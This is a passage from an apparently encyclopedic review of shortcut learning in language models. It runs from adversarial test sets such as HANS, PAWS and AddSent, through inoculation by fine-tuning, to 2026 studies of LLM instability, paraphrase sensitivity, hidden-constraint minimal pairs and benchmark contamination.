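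Two years earlier, Habernal and colleagues had added such mirrored items to their training data, and their neural models did no better than chance. They took this as a sign that nobody could solve the task from the words alone. That was true of balanced data but did not apply to their published test, which was unbalanced.

### Is the data or the model at fault?

A model can fail a diagnostic set because its training data never penalised the shortcut, or because it cannot learn the right rule. *Beyond Leaderboards*, a survey of this research by Schlegel, Nenadic and Batista-Navarro (2020), points out that a test set alone shows only what a model acquired from its particular training data. Researchers also need training examples to find out whether that kind of model can acquire the ability at all.

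When Zhang and colleagues added about 12,000 PAWS pairs to the Quora training data, BERT's accuracy on PAWS rose from 33.5% to 85.0%, and its accuracy on ordinary Quora questions stayed at 90.5%. With the same added pairs, the PAWS accuracy of a much simpler model, which represents a sentence by its words and two-word sequences, rose only from 29.0% to 30.0%. BERT had done poorly because it lacked suitable training data, but the simpler model could not make use of that data.

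In *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning* (2019), Liu, Schwartz and Smith turned this kind of reasoning into a procedure. They take a trained model, fine-tune it on a small number of diagnostic examples, and test it again on both the original and the diagnostic test. They distinguish three outcomes:

- The diagnostic score catches up and the original score holds. The original data probably lacked variety, and the diagnostic set did not reveal a weakness in this kind of model.
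- The diagnostic score stays low. The model has a more basic weakness, because it cannot adapt even after seeing examples.
- The original score falls. The two datasets conflict in some way, for instance because one has annotation artifacts that the other lacks.

Zhang and colleagues used a slightly different procedure, training on both kinds of data together. But BERT's result resembles the outcome in which a model catches up, while the simpler model's result resembles the one that points to a basic weakness in the model.

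By this standard, distractors also look like a problem with the data, but retraining on them gave little protection against a slightly different attack. Jia and Liang generated a raw AddSent sentence for each training example, without the workers' corrections, and retrained BiDAF on the original and altered examples together. Its F1 on AddSent was 70.4, compared with 34.8 for a copy trained only on the original data, and its F1 on unaltered examples barely changed (75.1 against 75.8). They then put the distractor at the start of the paragraph and used different fake answers, such as "Charles Babbage" where AddSent would have used "Jeff Dean". The retrained model scored 39.2, hardly better than the other copy's 34.3. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and reject the usual fake answers.

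A model can therefore catch up by learning either the intended rule or a new shortcut that works on the diagnostic examples. Inoculation does not reveal which it learned when the extra training examples and the diagnostic test come from the same generator, because the model is then tested on the same distribution it was trained on. According to *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation* (2024), Liu and colleagues suspected that their own fine-tuning had fitted a question-answering model to artifacts of the challenge set. The remedy is to test the retrained model on a second diagnostic set that poses the same problem in a different form.

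Training on PAWS does fairly well on such a check. Zhang and colleagues trained another model, DIIN, on PAWS pairs from Quora and tested it on PAWS pairs from Wikipedia. It scored 70.5 out of 100 on a combined measure of precision and recall, compared with 46.0 without PAWS training and 92.9 when trained on the Wikipedia pairs. Much of the improvement carried over to a new kind of text, although the same word-swapping program had helped to make both sets.

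Retraining on HANS had more mixed results. McCoy and colleagues argued that BERT probably had the grammatical knowledge it needed, but that training on MultiNLI had not taught it that entailment depends on telling subjects from objects. Another researcher had found that the same version of BERT was good at matching verbs to their subjects, which requires making this distinction. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the training data, BERT's accuracy rose to about 100% on every part of HANS, and its MultiNLI score did not fall.

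They then left some sentence types out of the added data and tested BERT on those. On pairs such as "Probably the artists saw the authors" and "The artists saw the authors", its accuracy still rose from 8% to 84%. But on pairs such as "The authors were supported by the tourists" and "The tourists supported the authors", where the first sentence entails the second, accuracy fell from 100% to 0%. The added data contained passive premises whose hypotheses did not follow, so BERT had probably learned that a passive premise rules out entailment.

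Pretraining can matter as well as fine-tuning data and the type of network. Ravuru and Srivastava also fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on MultiNLI. RoBERTa has nearly the same architecture as BERT, but its developers pretrained it for longer and on a much larger amount of general text. Without training on HANS-like examples, it averaged 80.5% on the non-entailed lexical-overlap pairs, compared with BERT's 9.5%, but it scored only 30.2% on the non-entailed subsequence pairs.

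## Whether large language models lost these weaknesses or hid them

Most of the evidence from 2017 to 2020 concerns models that newer ones have long since replaced. Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, warned researchers against citing those failures as if they described current systems. His main example is Jia and Liang's distractor attack. The best model in their study had an F1 of 81 on ordinary SQuAD questions and 39 under the AddSent version of the attack. By 2019, the pretrained model XLNet scored 89 and 69 on the same tests. This cut the error under the attack by about half, but papers kept citing the 2017 result as a fact about neural networks in general. XLNet still lost 20 points under the attack, so the weakness was smaller but still present.

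Bowman sampled ten papers that analysed pretrained models, all from one 2021 conference. None covered a model released after summer 2019, and five covered only BERT. Readers of such papers compare the successes of new models with the failures of old ones. Bowman also warns about test sets made only of items that a particular model got wrong. That model necessarily scores zero, and similar models will do badly too, however capable they are.

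*Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) reports early results for LLMs. On the non-entailed pairs of HANS, GPT-4 scored 100% for lexical overlap, 73.5% for subsequences and 80.0% for constituents, where BERT had never exceeded 16%. Llama 2 13B, a smaller open model, scored 42.2%, 6.0% and 0.8%. Yuan and colleagues also added a trivially true phrase, such as "and green is not red", to ordinary hypotheses, and GPT-4's accuracy fell from 85.6% to 54.3%. The negation may not be the only cause, because repeated phrases without negation, such as "and red is red", lowered accuracy to 67.4%.

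### Flips that cancel out

In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) tested newer models by putting about 10,000 tokens of meaningless, made-up words before each question and comparing each model's accuracy with and without them. The questions came from the benchmarks MMLU-Pro (many academic subjects), GPQA (graduate-level science), Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) and SimpleQA (short factual questions). Each model answered each question 20 times without the added text and 20 times with it, twice for each of ten different texts.

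For question *i*, let Δᵢ be the accuracy with the added text minus the accuracy without it. The researchers defined two measures:

- Instability is the average of |Δᵢ| over all questions, so gains and losses both count.
- Worst-tail degradation is the average loss among the tenth of questions with the most negative Δᵢ.

Suppose the text turns five answers out of 100 from always right to always wrong, and five others from always wrong to always right. Overall accuracy stays the same, but instability is 10%. Worst-tail degradation is 50%, because the worst ten questions are the five that became wrong and five that did not change.

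Both measures would be above zero even if the text had no effect. A model's twenty answers to a question vary by chance, taking absolute values prevents chance increases and decreases from cancelling out, and selecting the worst tenth favors questions whose scores fell by chance. To estimate this noise, Zhang and colleagues drew both groups of answers at random from those a model had given without the text, computed the two measures, and repeated this 1,000 times. They then subtracted the average from the observed values. For GPT-5.5 on GPQA, the raw worst-tail figure was 28.9 points, of which an estimated 16.8 were noise.

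The table gives the corrected GPQA results. The first five models ran without reasoning, so they did not work through a problem before answering. The last three ran either without reasoning or at their lowest reasoning setting.

| Model | Change in overall accuracy | Instability | Worst-tail degradation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | +0.6 | 4.9 | 12.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | −0.8 | 6.2 | 21.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.9 | 5.6 | 22.7 |
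| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | −0.2 | 3.0 | 7.7 |
| Grok 4.20 | +0.6 | 6.6 | 22.7 |
| Mistral Large 3 | −3.0 | 11.3 | 53.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | −2.1 | 1.2 | 8.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | +8.5 | 13.6 | 21.5 |

GPT-5.5's overall accuracy changed by at most 0.9 points on any of the four benchmarks, but its accuracy on the worst-affected tenth of questions fell by up to 12.2 points. That figure is imprecise because the worst tenth of GPQA is only 19 questions. As a check, the researchers picked the worst tenth using half of the answers and found a loss of 15.6 points on the other half (95% interval 6.9 to 24.4).

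These flips are real, but they don't look like shortcuts. A cue in widely shared training data should mislead different models on the same items. Each model's changes were fairly repeatable, yet the average correlation between models was 0.00 on MMLU-Pro. When the text made GPT-5.4 fail on that benchmark, the most common new error was a calculation mistake. The experiment also doesn't show how the models would handle AddSent, because made-up words contain nothing that a word-matching program could mistake for an answer.

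More reasoning helped considerably. When GPT-4.1 wrote out its steps before answering (chain-of-thought prompting), its worst-tail degradation on MMLU-Pro fell from 19.7 to 6.4 points. A low reasoning setting brought a similar improvement for GPT-5.4, but going from medium to high did not reduce the degradation further. A more accurate model can still be less stable. In a separate test on the older MMLU benchmark, the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 4 12B was 20 points more accurate than the base version, but its worst-tail degradation was 40.7 points, compared with 24.5 for the base version.

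### Rewordings, on average and at worst

In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) found that paraphrases now lower most models' average scores only slightly. They had GPT-4o reword the questions of six multiple-choice benchmarks by changing words, changing grammar, or rewriting freely. For each model, they took the largest of the three accuracy drops on each benchmark and averaged these across the benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.5 lost 0.38 points and GPT-5, with minimal reasoning, lost 5.66. None of six open-weight models from the Qwen and Llama families lost more than 1.18.

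Cruder edits to words, such as typos and odd spacing, lowered scores more. Claude Opus 4.5 lost 6.49 points and GPT-5 lost 9.32. Chain-of-thought prompting hardly helped here, reducing Claude's average loss on three such edits from 2.79 to 2.38 points.

The small paraphrase drops may understate how sensitive models are to wording. Romanou and colleagues point out that an LLM may make a question easier by rewriting it, because it may standardise the language or produce the kind of text that models prefer. Answers that change from wrong to right can also offset those that change from right to wrong in the average, as happened with the made-up words. But each model answered each version only once, so some of GPT-5's loss could be chance. Scoring can also exaggerate sensitivity. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) tested seven LLMs with twelve prompt templates and traced much of the variation to graders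 that rejected correct answers phrased in unexpected ways.

Testing several paraphrases of each question exposes errors that a single paraphrase misses. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) reworded factual questions that GPT-5 had answered correctly. On the SimpleQuestions set, about 10% of the answers became wrong under a single paraphrase, and about a quarter became wrong under at least one of five. If every paraphrase had an independent 10% chance of causing an error, the second figure would be about 41% (1 − 0.9⁵), so the errors must cluster on certain questions.

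*The Wording Effect* (Thakur, An and colleagues, 2026) reports the lowest scores. It tested eight open-weight models, with 7 to 34 billion parameters, on about 20 rewordings of each problem. One model, Phi-4, solved 93.4% of a set of school arithmetic problems as originally worded, but only 38.2% under every wording. It solved 99.2% under at least one wording.

The worst-case figure is low mainly because a problem counts as solved only if the model answers every rewording correctly. A model that answers each of 20 independent rewordings correctly 96% of the time gets all 20 right on only 44% of problems (0.96²⁰). Invalid rewordings lower the figure in the same way. If 2% of them changed the answer, even a perfect solver would pass all 20 on only 67% of problems. LLMs wrote and checked these rewordings, and Thakur and colleagues did not have people validate the checks.

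In one of their examples, the original problem gives the thicknesses of some books and asks for the total. A rewording turns it into a series of questions, and Phi-4 replied that it had too little information. The part of the rewording printed in the paper contains none of the thicknesses, so Phi-4 may have been right. Rewordings of this type turned 48.9% of correct answers into wrong ones, more than any other type. Largely the same types were the most harmful across all eight models, but this would also happen if those types more often damaged the problem itself.

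### Errors that only pairs reveal

In February 2026, a question spread on social media in which a user wants to wash their car at a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. All four chat assistants in the original post recommended walking, although the car has to be at the car wash. A model that answers "drive" may have taken this into account, or it may default to "drive" as the safe answer.

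Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, used minimal pairs to separate the two explanations. Their benchmark, CORE-100, has 100 everyday choices in two versions, one with an unstated constraint and one in which a small edit removes it. In one pair, the edit replaces a couch, which is too heavy to carry, with a lamp. Five people judged each version, and a pair qualified only if they largely agreed on the better action and the edit reversed their choice.

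A model's selectivity is *p*ₐ − *p*ᵣ, where *p*ₐ is how often it chooses the action the constraint requires when the constraint applies, and *p*ᵣ is how often it chooses the same action after the edit. A model that always takes the cautious option has a selectivity of zero because *p*ₐ and *p*ᵣ are both 1.

| Model | Constraint applies (*p*ₐ) | Constraint removed (*p*ᵣ) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
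| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.84 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 |

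Claude Opus 4.6 always respected the constraint when it applied, but acted as if it still applied in 18% of trials after the edit. It would rank first on a test made only of constrained questions, but it ranks fourth on selectivity. The human figure of 10% is probably too low as a baseline, because the same people's ratings decided which pairs to keep. Even so, the models' errors were systematic. Random mistakes would sometimes lead a model to choose the wrong action in most trials of both versions of a pair, but this happened only once.

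Models also still make the original car-wash mistake. When an object had to be at the destination, the ten models together chose the required action 73% of the time, compared with 92% to 100% for other kinds of constraint. When asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the models chose driving only 46% of the time on average.

Li and colleagues traced this mistake to the distance cue by varying the distance to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres in seven open-weight models. Each model's preference for walking fell with distance, much as it did for a trip to a coffee shop. The need to bring the car only shifted preferences towards driving across all distances, whereas a model that followed this constraint would prefer driving at every distance. GPT-OSS-120B gave the right answer because it had little preference for walking even at short distances, but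 that preference still varied with distance.

Prompting the models to reason did not solve the problem. The three prompts tested on four models included a request to think step by step and another to list the conditions for reaching the goal. Only one of the twelve combinations of prompt and model reliably improved selectivity, and by just 0.04. Listing conditions left GPT-5.4's accuracy on constrained questions unchanged but made the model more likely to apply constraints that were not present.

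### Teaching a language model a shortcut

Large-scale pretraining doesn't prevent a model from learning new shortcuts during fine-tuning. In *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, Singh (2026) fine-tuned two small LLMs to classify film reviews, after putting many negative reviews in capitals and many positive ones in lower case. When 99% of the training examples had this cue, the accuracy of Llama 3.2 1B on unaltered reviews fell from 93.2% to 49.0%, no better than guessing. Gemma 3 1B fell from 91.8% to 60.2%. A similar bias in word overlap reduced accuracy less on MultiNLI, where Llama scored 95.8% when overlap agreed with the label and 81.1% when overlap was uninformative.

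Grammar can also serve as the cue. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OLMo 2 models on facts, using one sentence pattern for each kind of fact. The largest model completed 94% of facts correctly in the usual pattern, and 93% even when antonyms had changed the sentence's meaning. Its accuracy fell to 40% when a fact appeared in the pattern for another kind of fact. Accuracy was only 13% when random words were arranged in the usual pattern, so the pattern alone was not sufficient. GPT-4o's accuracy dropped similarly on a sentiment task, but Shaib and colleagues call that result speculative because they do not know whether GPT-4o was trained on the data. They did not test reasoning models.

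### Whether models have seen the tests

Public diagnostic sets lose their value if models train on them. *Structure, Association, and Decision Value* (2026) describes a likely case involving XNLI, a multilingual NLI benchmark. A version of XLM-R-large answered every English test item correctly but scored 52.3% on African languages that XNLI does not cover. Those languages may also be harder for it, and its documentation doesn't specify which data it trained on. Another model, whose documentation lists XNLI's development items as training data, scored 100% on the English development items and 89% on the test items.

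Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, examined whether memory explains an old puzzle about MultiNLI, namely that models still answer many items correctly after someone deletes all the nouns. They measured how much of a model's advantage over guessing survives:

retention = 100 × (accuracy after deletion − chance) / (ordinary accuracy − chance)

Seven LLMs that answered without reasoning retained 36% to 70% on MultiNLI but only 14% to 29% on ANLI, a dataset whose writers tried to fool strong models and so left fewer simple cues. The models were Qwen3.8-27B, Muse Glimmer 30B, two sizes of OLMo 3, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Mistral Large 3.

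Memorization did not seem to explain the models' robustness. A public collection of OLMo training text contained 13-word sequences from the premises of 21% of MultiNLI items and over 70% of items in the first two rounds of ANLI, which draw on Wikipedia. Models with more exposure to an item's premise were no more robust on that item. However, searching for exact matches would miss reworded copies, and most developers do not publish their training data.

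The best evidence comes from 368 new items based on Wikipedia text written after the start of September 2026. LLMs wrote hypotheses for most of them, some in MultiNLI's style and some under instructions to avoid its known cues, and volunteers checked the labels. When the researchers deleted nouns, every LLM retained more of its performance on the MultiNLI-style items. When they instead deleted function words, which include "not", the advantage reversed. The results show that LLMs can still use the old cues when other information is missing, but not that they rely on them when given both full sentences.

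An eighth model, Grok 4.7, reasoned before answering and retained 38% on ANLI, nearly as much as the 43% it retained on MultiNLI. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis advise caution about this exception, which is based on one model and 400 items per task.

### Lost, hidden or replaced

The argument that models lost their weaknesses is strongest for specific shortcut rules. In the test by Yuan and colleagues, GPT-4 rejected every non-entailed lexical-overlap pair, whereas BERT had accepted most of them. The small average losses from paraphrases and the benefits of reasoning also support this argument, but neither shows how current models respond to a distractor written to resemble an answer.

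Unstable answers matter to anyone who depends on a particular answer, but they are weak support for the claim that models merely hid their shortcuts. A shortcut should predict which questions a model will get wrong and in which direction. The pairs from Li and colleagues are better evidence because the models' errors follow a recognisable preference for caution or a short distance. The tests of 2017 to 2020 did not look for either cue. Models could have lost some of the old shortcuts and still have others that those tests would miss.

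Bowman's warning also applies to these newer studies. None tested the strongest models available by December 2026, and several turned reasoning off or kept it to a minimum. The instability of GPT-5.5 is therefore a poor guide to how it behaves when it reasons. The results on hidden constraints are harder to dismiss because Li and colleagues left each model's reasoning at its default setting and still found the errors.
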